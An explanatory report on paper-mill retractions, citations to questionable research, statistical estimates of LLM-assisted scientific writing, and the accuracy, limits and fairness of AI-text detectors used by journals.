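Under COPE's 2025 guidance, Retraction Watch reports, a journal should offer authors who were not involved in the fraud a new review of their paper before retracting it. That would let honest research stay published even if a corrupt editor had handled it. It would not help much if the journal checks only whether the process was manipulated, and not which authors were involved.

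A fair notice would also identify the evidence against each paper, such as an irrelevant reference or a duplicated review. Publishers may hold back details that could help paper mills, as Hindawi did with its new defences. But quoting a nonsensical sentence from a published article is much less likely to help them, because anyone can already read it.

A journal can warn readers about a paper while giving its authors time to respond. Library Learning Space reports that COPE encourages editors to publish an expression of concern when they cannot resolve a credible problem quickly. COPE set no deadline for the final decision, but it does not want uncooperative authors to delay it.

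Authors may also lose their publication fees. Hindawi's terms ruled out refunds, according to a reader who quoted them in a comment on Retraction Watch's report on the first 511 retractions. An honest author whose paper went to a corrupt guest editor could therefore lose both the publication and the fee.

### Citations that outlive the papers

A retraction does not remove a paper from the reference lists of other articles. Gao and colleagues counted 26,649 citations to 11,080 retracted Hindawi papers by April 2024, an average of 2.4 each, though about 39% of the papers had none. Cabanac puts the total number of citations to Hindawi's retracted papers at more than 35,000, NewsClick reports.

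Neither total separates citations made before a retraction from those made afterwards. Some presumably came from other mill papers, since mills also sell citations. But fake papers can do damage even if hardly anyone reads them. An investigator quoted by Medical Brief points out that review articles combine fake papers with other studies, which brings their claims into the mainstream literature.

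Most suspect papers also carry no retraction notice to warn people who cite them. In *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) followed up 120 papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network. Papers listed this supposed research group as an author's affiliation or a funder, but the investigators found no record of it in registries of research institutions, and its co-authorship pattern resembled that of a business selling authorship. The case became public in 2022, but by late 2025 publishers had retracted only three of the 120 papers. Together, the papers had 7,042 citations, and all but five had been cited at least once.

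In August 2026, McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, examined a much larger set of nearly 2,000 publications connected with the network:

| Cited in | Publications | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 480 | 24% |
| Policy documents | 57 | 3% |
| Clinical guidelines | 12 | 0.6% |

McIntosh concludes that questionable research is as likely as other literature to influence policy and medical practice. But a citation is only a rough measure of influence, because patents often cite papers as background and a guideline can cite a study to reject it.

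It is also unclear how many of the 2,000 papers were for sale. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes them as papers with at least one co-author who listed the network as an affiliation. Yet the earlier study's full-text search of the literature in January 2026 found the network's name in only 140 documents. The larger set therefore probably includes other work by people connected with the network, some of which may be sound. Even so, the 12 guideline citations are worth checking individually, because doctors may base treatment on a guideline's recommendations.

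Exposure did little to interrupt the authors' careers. McIntosh traced 278 of them and found that more than 90% continued to publish after 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant. Some may not have known what they had joined, so this is not necessarily unjust. Still, funders and employers rarely seem to treat such a connection as disqualifying.

### Why retractions do not measure fraud

The number of retractions depends on how many bad papers exist, how many people find, and how often the publisher acts. Suppose one journal has 100 fake papers, finds 80 and retracts 72, while another has 500, finds 50 and retracts 25. The second journal has five times as many fakes but about a third as many retractions.

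Hindawi's record shows that annual retraction figures can be misleading. It published most of the 11,371 papers in 2022 but retracted only 351 papers that year. Retractions surged in 2023, when it was removing bad papers faster than it was publishing them. Similarly, Elsevier's *Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy* retracted 136 papers in 2026 because the publisher's integrity team had carried out a comprehensive review, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026). A journal with the same problems but no such review would look cleaner because it would retract fewer papers.

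Retraction rates also vary roughly a hundredfold between publishers, according to a comparison of ten by Jonas Oppenlaender, a researcher at the University of Oulu. Oppenlaender attributes the variation partly to differences in editorial culture and detection, as well as in misconduct. Elsevier had the lowest rate of the nine publishers with the most retractions and was the most likely to reinstate a retracted article.

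Retraction Watch's database lists about 61,000 retractions across all publishers from 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). Publishers now retract about two papers in every 1,000 each year. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student in Tallinn who studies these records, calls that a measure of "cleanup". Medical Brief reports an estimate that paper mills alone have produced hundreds of thousands of articles, many times the number publishers have retracted for any reason.

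The reasons given for retractions are also a poor guide to which kinds of fraud are common. Sokolov collected nearly 15,000 retraction records in computer science and found that about seven in ten notices mentioned problems with peer review, while fewer than 2% of cases involved direct misconduct over authorship. But authorship is easy to buy. In an experiment published in September 2026, the Estonian science news site Novaator secured a place on a ready-to-publish paper with $800 and a few WhatsApp messages. Publishers can find little evidence of such a sale, because the buyer's name looks like any other on the paper.

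## How much scientific writing now comes from language models?

By December 2025, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, put the share for astronomy at 87% in the first half of 2026. Both teams estimated the share for a whole collection of papers from changes in its vocabulary, which is possible even when nobody can tell which individual papers were assisted.

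### Chatbot phrases left in papers

The crudest evidence is leftover chatbot text such as "Regenerate Response". According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*, a paper in the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* contained "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Other papers include a chatbot's disclaimer that it is an AI language model.

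In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed 500 examples, most of them recognisable by wording of this kind. They seemed to appear in journals with higher citation rates and higher publication fees, which should be able to afford careful checks before publication.

A leftover phrase is very strong evidence that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer, unless the paper is about chatbots and quotes one. But searching for these phrases finds only papers that the authors, reviewers and editors all failed to read properly. Glynn thinks the 500 are a small fraction of the total. Word counts suggest that language models helped with at least 200,000 biomedical papers in 2024.

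### Counting excess words

That larger figure comes from Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed their approach from studies that estimated the Covid pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

The team took 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They drew a straight line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected many papers, and extended it to 2024. The word's excess is its actual 2024 share minus the share projected by the line.

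Suppose the line predicts that 0.5% of abstracts will contain a word, and 2.5% do. If language models caused the whole increase, they must have affected at least 2% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using that word.

For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is so rare that its gap was small. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points. A separate list of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

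New research topics also change vocabulary, but they mostly add nouns, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "coronavirus" in 2020. The 2024 list contains 379 style words, two-thirds of them verbs. A new disease would not lead authors across biomedicine to start writing "showcasing". From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point.

The lower bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in East Asia may well use the models more, since many of them write in a second language. But native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices, which would cause the method to miss more of their use.

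Holzwarth and two members of the earlier team later found a tighter bound:

share of assisted papers ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, a gap of 17 points. Only the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word could add to this gap, so language models must have affected at least 17/67 of all abstracts, or 25%.

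If nearly every assisted paper contains at least one word from the list, this bound is close to the true share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried lists of different lengths and kept the one that gave the highest bound without too much statistical noise. On simulated collections, the result was within two percentage points of the true share. But the simulations supplied the expected word frequencies, so they did not test whether a line fitted to frequencies from 2018 to 2022 predicts how people would have written in 2025 without language models.

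The estimate depends heavily on the formula. For 2024, the new method gives 31% of abstracts, more than twice the earlier lower bound, although the two collections of papers are not identical.

### Solving for the machine share

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, treated a collection as a blend of human and machine sentences. For any word,

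observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × machine frequency

where α is the share of machine sentences. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of machine sentences and 2% of the sentences in the collection, α must be 25%. One word would make a shaky estimate, so the team used the whole vocabulary and chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable.

This mixture method needs a sample of machine text on the same subjects as the human text. The team took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had a language model reduce each one to an outline, and had it expand the outline into a full paragraph. The content stayed roughly the same, so the differences in vocabulary came mainly from the model's style.

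To test the method, the team mixed human and machine text in known proportions, with machine text making up 0% to 25%. Every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. The method also estimated that 2.4% of sentences in computer science abstracts from November 2022 were machine-written, when the true share was probably close to zero, so the later figures are probably a couple of percentage points too high.

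By September 2024, an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts came from language models, compared with 8.9% in journals of the Nature group and 7.7% in mathematics. Because these are shares of sentences, not papers, 22.5% could mean that fewer than a quarter of authors had a model rewrite their whole abstract, or that nearly all of them had it rewrite a few sentences. When the team had a model only proofread some abstracts, the estimate rose by about one percentage point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting.

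The weakness of a mixture estimate is its sample of machine text, because scientists may use other models and give them other instructions. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 18% and 35%. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), the mixture estimate for computer science in 2025 was 28.2% for review papers, which summarise earlier research, and 18.9% for other papers. The second figure is lower than Liang and colleagues' estimate for 2024. This may be due to different samples, or to newer models whose style no longer matches the machine text used for comparison.

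### The newest estimates

More recent studies of full papers give much higher figures. *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) scored 7.3 million articles from four publishers on their use of 228 words that suddenly became popular after 2022. The share with signs of AI influence was 12% in 2023 and 57% in 2025.

| Study | Text examined | Period | Estimate |
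|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% of sentences |
| Siler | Full articles, four publishers | 2025 | 57% of articles |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% of papers |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers |
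| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | 2025 | 54% of papers |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | January to June 2026 | 87% of papers |

Estimates are higher for full papers than for abstracts, partly because one assisted paragraph is enough for a paper to count. But length alone can also inflate the estimate. Saad and Ting applied the biomedical team's method to astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy", "redshift" and "observed", which there is no reason to expect language models to overuse. The estimate should have been zero but was 51%. The median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word.

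This casts some doubt on the 89% for biomedicine. But Holzwarth and colleagues also ran their method on random passages of 255 words, so that length could not affect the result. In December 2025 they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of passages from methods sections. Whatever the exact figure, it is fairly safe to say that most biomedical papers had some AI help by then. Surveys are consistent with this. In one that Wiley ran in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

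Saad and Ting avoided the length problem by counting how often 38 marker words occurred in each paper, relative to its length. They still faced another ambiguity, because the overall frequency of these words isn't enough to determine how many papers were assisted. If 20% of papers are assisted and use marker words 3.5 times as often as the rest, the words are 1.5 times as common as expected across the whole collection. The total is the same if every paper is assisted but uses the words only 1.5 times as often as expected.

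The team solved this by finding papers that were certainly AI-assisted. They searched 207,111 astronomy papers for statements that the authors had used a language model, found 392 papers with such statements, and measured how often those papers used the marker words. Without these papers as a reference, the team's own model had estimated from the neutral words that 57% of papers were AI-assisted.

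The estimated share of assisted papers was 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The last figure has a statistical margin of about ten points either way. The estimates depend on how common the marker words would have become without AI. The team assumed that the words' slow rise before 2020 had continued, which gives the lowest estimates. If the rise had stopped in 2020, the figure for 2025 would be about 80%. No combination of assumptions they tried put it below 36%.

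The anchor is the least certain part, because authors who admit to using a model may edit its output differently from those who use one without saying so. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers contained a declaration of model use.

### Marker words come and go

In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve", "intricate" and other words on the lists began to decline in arXiv abstracts almost at once. Authors probably heard about the words and took them out. Other researchers had suggested that a new model, GPT-4o, caused the decline, but OpenAI released it in May, after the decline had begun, and its output would have taken time to reach finished papers. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, continued to rise, presumably because it looks ordinary in a scientific paper.

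The models have changed as well. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (*Beyond Via*, 2026) had older and newer models from four companies revise 2,000 abstracts from 2022 and write titles for them. The newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Some tended to put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and from 2025 both words became clearly more common than expected in the titles of real papers.

Some markers have reversed direction. "Together" became rarer in arXiv abstracts and then rose quickly, probably because older models rarely use the word and newer ones use it often. An analyst relying on old lists would have counted it as a sign of human writing. Some steadier signs are words that hardly anyone would think to edit, such as "the" and "of". Most of the models use these two words less than people do, and both have declined in real abstracts.

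Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, tracked such changes in 638,937 preprints up to April 2026. Use of "insight" rose and then fell, while use of "across" was still rising. Average word length also began to grow faster after 2022, and sentences had fewer clauses nested inside other clauses. An author can easily delete "delve" but would struggle to notice a change in average word length. The researchers do not attribute any single change to language models, because scientific style was already changing before 2022.

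The marker words have become a weaker signal over time, which never happened with SCIgen's fingerprints. In astronomy, assisted papers used the marker words 3.5 times as often as expected in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Anyone who still assumed the 2023 figure would badly underestimate current use of language models, and might even report a decline.

### The human baseline is contaminated

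All these estimates compare current papers with what people would have written without AI, which nobody has been able to observe since late 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues accept that extending the old trend becomes harder to defend each year.

People may pick up a model's favourite words from the papers they read and use them when writing unassisted. The excess-word method would count that as AI use and overestimate the share. People may also avoid words that have become suspicious, including some they used to write naturally, which would make the estimate too low. There is some evidence of both. Kobak and colleagues expect imitation to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use, which seems reasonable for the sudden changes of 2023 and 2024. The argument is weaker for 2026, because people have been reading AI-assisted papers for more than three years.

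In 2022, 92% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%, so a student learning to write papers now will find this vocabulary almost everywhere.

AI-assisted text can also get into the collections researchers use as examples of human writing. Saad and Ting dated each paper by its first submission but took the text from its latest version. A paper posted in 2019 and revised with a chatbot in 2024 would therefore count as human writing from 2019. Enough such papers would make the marker words seem more common in human writing than they were, hiding some of the real increase.

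This problem is much larger for anyone who builds a new reference collection from recent papers. In TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'*, the computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı warns that software trained on such a collection will learn to treat AI wording as human. Mıhcı has a commercial interest as the founder of HumanizeMy.ai, but the argument is sound and does not depend on the company's data. Hubarava and Ineichen note that the same papers can also become training data for the next generation of language models, which would bring human and machine vocabulary closer together.

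Papers saved in their original form before November 2022 will stay almost free of chatbot text. But they show how scientists wrote then, so they become less useful as a guide to unassisted writing as the language changes.

### Influence on wording is not fraud

The estimates measure AI's influence on wording, not fraud. Siler's 57% includes articles that AI influenced only slightly and some that a model wrote almost entirely. In astronomy, nearly all authors who declared using a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. Saad and Ting do not interpret their result as evidence of widespread misconduct, and add that many journals already permit this kind of help.

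There is weak evidence that researchers use language models to mass-produce papers. In computer science, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had modified 22.9% of the sentences in abstracts by first authors who posted at least three preprints a year, compared with 20.0% for first authors who posted fewer. The gap is small, and busy researchers have honest reasons to save time on writing.

AI wording is now so common that it barely helps identify fake papers. Suppose 2% of the papers in a field are fake, a language model wrote all of the fake ones, and 87% of all papers in the field contain AI wording. Then 2 in 87 papers with AI wording, or 2.3%, would be fake, which is only slightly higher than the 2% among all papers.

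## Can a detector prove that a particular paper was written by AI?

The best detectors of 2026 rarely mistake human writing for AI, so a high score is strong evidence that a language model produced much of a paper's wording. It is not proof, because an editor has no source to check it against, whereas comparing a spun abstract with its source reveals the copying. A high score also doesn't show whether the authors broke a rule, since many journals permit some help from AI.

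### Two ways to build a detector

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by estimating the probability of each possible next word, and it can make the same estimates for a text that somebody else wrote. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on through all n words. If four words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Language models favour probable words, so low perplexity points to AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also looks at how much the predictability varies over the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it.

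DetectGPT, a detection method from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks whether they lower the probability a language model gives it. They usually do if the model wrote the text, but the effect is less consistent if a person did. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that such methods work best with access to the model that wrote the text. An editor rarely knows which model that was.

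Predictable wording is also a doubtful sign of AI writing in science, where much of what people write is formulaic. Thousands of methods sections describe the same procedures in nearly the same words.

The other main design is a classifier, a neural network that learns from examples. Its developers collect human texts, have language models write others on the same subjects, and train the network to tell the two apart. If the subjects differed, the network might learn to separate texts by subject instead of by whether a human or an AI wrote them. Pangram, the detector that most of the journals and conferences discussed below have used, is a classifier. Its developers repeatedly look for human texts that it mistakes for AI and train it on those. Bradley Emi of Pangram calls keeping these false positives down one of the most important parts of the company's work (Emi (2025), in *All About False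 Positives in AI Detectors*).

A classifier can go out of date because it learned only from models that existed when its developers trained it. The GPT-2 detector that gave high scores to translated abstracts in 2021 is one such classifier.

### What the tests found

The first tools for detecting ChatGPT were poor. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran 54 documents through 14 tools. There were nine documents of each type, with two sets of unedited ChatGPT text:

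| Type of document | Clearly correct verdicts, average of 14 tools |
|---|---|
| Written by a person in English | 94% |
| Written by a person in another language, then machine-translated | 69% |
| Written by ChatGPT | 66% |
| Written by ChatGPT, then edited by hand | 30% |
| Written by ChatGPT, then reworded by software | 15% |

The best tool, Turnitin, was clearly right about only 41 of the 54 documents. Another tool classified every document as human-written, so it produced no false positives but detected no AI text. GPTZero's verdicts would have led a teacher to make false accusations about nine of the 18 human-written documents, including six translations.

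Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020 and had four language models write counterparts: GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The passages ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. The table shows the results when the detectors flagged every passage with a score of at least 0.5 out of 1:

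| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2 output | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed very few AI passages only because it flagged almost everything. Originality.ai's miss rate fell to between 0% and 4.5% when Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text, but those thresholds were 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. An editor would need to know the right threshold for journal articles, which the study did not include. Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing a tolerable false positive rate, then setting the threshold to match. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% without missing many more AI passages.

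A detector that wrongly flags none of the N human-written texts in a test could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence. For 1,992 passages, that is 0.15%.

Epoch AI's test included scientific writing and newer models. It used versions of three detectors from June 2026 and 495 human passages of about 500 words, a third of them from papers on arXiv. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a passage in the style of each author, then another on the same topic from a simple request:

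| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI missed, simple request | AI missed, imitated style | AI missed, imitated style, science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

Science was the hardest subject for all three detectors. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Gemini imitated a scientist, but only one of the 33 in which Gemini imitated a fiction writer. Scientists may have less individual style for a model to get wrong. Epoch AI used a strict standard, counting "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's overall miss rate for imitated style from 10% to 6%.

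Only 165 of the human passages were scientific, so the test cannot rule out a false positive rate of nearly 2% for science. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports a much larger test at the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which employs them both and publishes ten journals. They ran a detector on manuscripts from 2021 to 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) identifies the detector as Pangram. It flagged 40 of the 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, or 0.22%, and only seven of those scored 0.9 or above. The rate was 0.07% for methods sections, where the researchers had expected more false positives.

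The AACR's sample provides the best evidence on false positives in scientific papers. A detector may do well on old published articles because its developers trained it on them, but this sample consists of submissions, many of which were presumably never published in that form.

### What rewriting does to the scores

Rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect, but how much harder depends heavily on the detector. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer passages and up to 21% of the shorter ones, and GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories.

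Sadasivan and colleagues measured larger drops when they tested older detectors on text that software had rewritten repeatedly. OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector, set to a false positive rate of 1%, caught every AI passage before the rewriting and 60% afterwards. DetectGPT rated the AI passage as more likely to be AI than the human one in 96.5% of pairs before the rewriting and 25.2% afterwards, which is worse than guessing. Human judges thought that only about 70% of the rewritten passages had kept their content well.

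The computer scientist Patrick Traynor and his team reached a harsher verdict, concluding that current detectors are neither effective nor robust enough for judging publications (University of Florida, 2026). Their conclusion about effectiveness is hard to reconcile with the AACR's results for ordinary manuscripts. Their doubt about robustness is better founded, because Epoch AI did not test rewriting and Jabarian and Imas tried only one rewriting tool. An editor can therefore give considerable weight to a high score from a good detector, but should not treat a low score as proof that a person wrote the paper.

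### How many accusations would be wrong?

Suppose a publisher uses a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate to screen 100,000 papers, 2% of which are machine-generated. The detector flags 1,900 of the 2,000 generated papers and wrongly flags 980 of the 98,000 others, so about a third of the flagged papers are not machine-generated.

If generated papers are as rare as SCIgen papers were in computing, at 75 per million, there are only seven or eight to find. The same detector catches about seven and wrongly flags 1,000. The table adds the false positive rate that the AACR measured for abstracts, and the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram claims:

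| Generated papers | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 66% |
| 2% | 0.22% | 1,900 | 216 | 90% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 1,900 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 75 per million | 1% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 75 per million | 0.01% | 7 | 10 | about 40% |

Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 may be somewhat optimistic. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, found one false positive in a sample of 800. At the claimed rate, a sample that size would contain a false positive only about 8% of the time. One error is too few to refute the claim, and Wheeler still rates Pangram as clearly better than its competitors.

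Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector screening all of the roughly 119,000 papers published each week would wrongly flag about a dozen. Their authors would have little to say in their defence. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client and heard that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word, and has since changed her style. No outsider can confirm her account from the text alone. Agreement among several detectors adds little evidence if they all rely on the same features of her prose.

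When AI text is common, a smaller share of a detector's flags are false accusations. The AACR's detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. If 23% of 100,000 papers contain AI text, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 21,850 papers correctly and 770 wrongly, so 97% of its flags are correct. But a correct flag only identifies AI wording, which doesn't show that the research is fake.

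### Could detection become impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that overlap between human and machine writing limits how well even the best possible detector can perform. They measure the overlap by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that people and machines will produce a text from any given set. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

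Suppose human and machine sentences differ in only one way: 10% of human sentences contain the word "crucial", compared with 30% of machine sentences. TV is then 0.2. A detector that flags every sentence containing the word has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%. No detector can do better than this gap of 20 percentage points, because

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

An editor who insists on a false positive rate of 1% could therefore catch at most 21% of the machine sentences.

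The theorem summarises this limit over all possible thresholds. Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect detector. Adding up the inequality above over all false positive rates gives

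area under the curve ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the area can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as language models write more like people, TV may shrink and detection may become harder.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that an investigator often has more than one text. Of 100 independent sentences from one source, on average 10 will contain "crucial" if the source is human and 30 if it is a machine. A detector that flags any set with at least 20 will be wrong about 0.2% of human sets and 0.9% of machine sets, although it could do almost nothing with a single sentence. In general, the TV between sets of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts,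 so halving it means the investigator needs about four times as many.

Their example is an investigator who can collect hundreds of posts from a social media account and wants to know whether a bot wrote them. A survey of the dispute, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), adds that a longer text helps in the same way.

A whole paper therefore offers more evidence than an abstract, but its sentences are not independent. A scientist who loves the word "crucial" will use it throughout. A detector could mistake a hundred of that person's sentences for a machine's, and another hundred from the same paper would not correct the mistake. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a result for texts that depend on one another, but an editor cannot use a formula to determine whether a habit comes from the author or the software.

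Such habits matter much less in a collection by thousands of authors, because they largely average out. The signal is fainter, though, if only part of the collection is machine-written. If a tenth of the sentences come from machines and TV is 0.2, the mixture is only 0.02 away from purely human writing, and an investigator needs about 100 times as many sentences as if machines had written the whole collection. A database of millions of abstracts can supply them. Researchers can therefore estimate AI use across a whole field with some confidence, even when they can't be sure about any one paper.

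A detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, so a detector that catches nearly everything with almost no false positives shows that TV is close to 1. Epoch AI found this level of accuracy on 500-word passages that models wrote from simple requests, so as of 2026, better models had not yet made their ordinary output hard to distinguish from human writing. For Gemini's imitations of scientists, Pangram's 52% recall shows only that TV is at least about 0.5. A better detector might catch more, or Pangram might already be near the limit.

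In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) similarly think that researchers disagree about detectability mainly because they make different assumptions about how people use and edit LLM output.

### Are second-language writers at greater risk?

Detectors may treat people who write in a second language unfairly. Geng and Poibeau cite 2023 experiments in which certain detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, and a 2025 study by Li and Wan in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English. Detectors that measure how predictable a text is seem especially prone to this bias, because learners rely on common words and standard constructions.

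Translation software raises the risk of a false accusation. The 14 tools that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested would have led to false accusations in 2.4% of cases for documents written in English and 11.1% for translated ones.

The newer evidence is more reassuring, at least for Pangram. Its 0.22% false positive rate at the AACR covers authors from all countries. Even if second-language writers had submitted only half of the 18,467 abstracts but all 40 that were wrongly flagged, their false positive rate would have been 0.43%.

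*Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that a blogger known as Cremieux tested a claim that detectors are biased against African writers. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024, but flagged many from 2025 and 2026. If the magazine's house style had caused the flags, Pangram should have flagged the older articles too. With a sample this small, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Pangram might also have seen the old articles in training, an objection that Cremieux addresses.

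Even a detector with no false positives would flag second-language writers more often, because they use AI more. At the AACR, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to submit AI text. A journal that punishes AI wording will therefore punish authors at institutions elsewhere at more than twice the rate, including people who used AI only to bring their English up to a native speaker's level.

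### Editing and generation can look alike

Most journals that restrict AI still allow authors to use it for language editing, so editors need to know what the model did. Evanko and Di Natale state that their analysis could not tell whether a model had written text from scratch or had translated or edited it. Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, report the same difficulty in telling whether a model wrote a review or polished it. Geng and Poibeau think the problem starts with the lack of an agreed definition of "LLM-generated text". Some definitions include anything a machine has modified.

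The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested the detector Pangram before enforcing a rule on AI use in 2026. The rule covered position papers, which argue for a point of view. People had to write these papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. The chairs took 100-word passages from ten papers published before ChatGPT and had GPT-5.5 alter them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted uses such as proofreading, but it flagged those that broke the rule, such as passages GPT-5.5 had written from a one-sentence plan (NeurIPS (2026)). When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the AI had written 20% or less.

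This is encouraging, but ten passages is a very small sample, and the difficult cases lie between the extremes. The chairs classed heavy line editing, translation, and repeated revision by a person and a model as borderline.

The percentage that Pangram reports for a whole paper is also easy to misread. The program divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, flags each window whose probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75, and reports the share it has flagged. A score of 100% means that every window was flagged, which could happen even if a person wrote many of the sentences. With these default windows, 42.7% of the 2026 submissions scored at least 90%, compared with only 12.7% when the windows were about 100 words. The smaller windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. Three of the ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT generate entirely scored below 90%.

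### What journals and conferences do with the scores

The AACR's study shows that a publisher can use a detector to estimate AI use across its journals as a whole. Besides the 23% of abstracts, the detector flagged 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments from 2024. Manuscripts with AI text were more likely to be rejected before peer review, wherever the authors worked. After the journals banned AI from reviewing in late 2023, detections in reviews fell for one quarter and then began rising again. Fewer than 25% of the authors who used AI disclosed it, although the AACR required them to.

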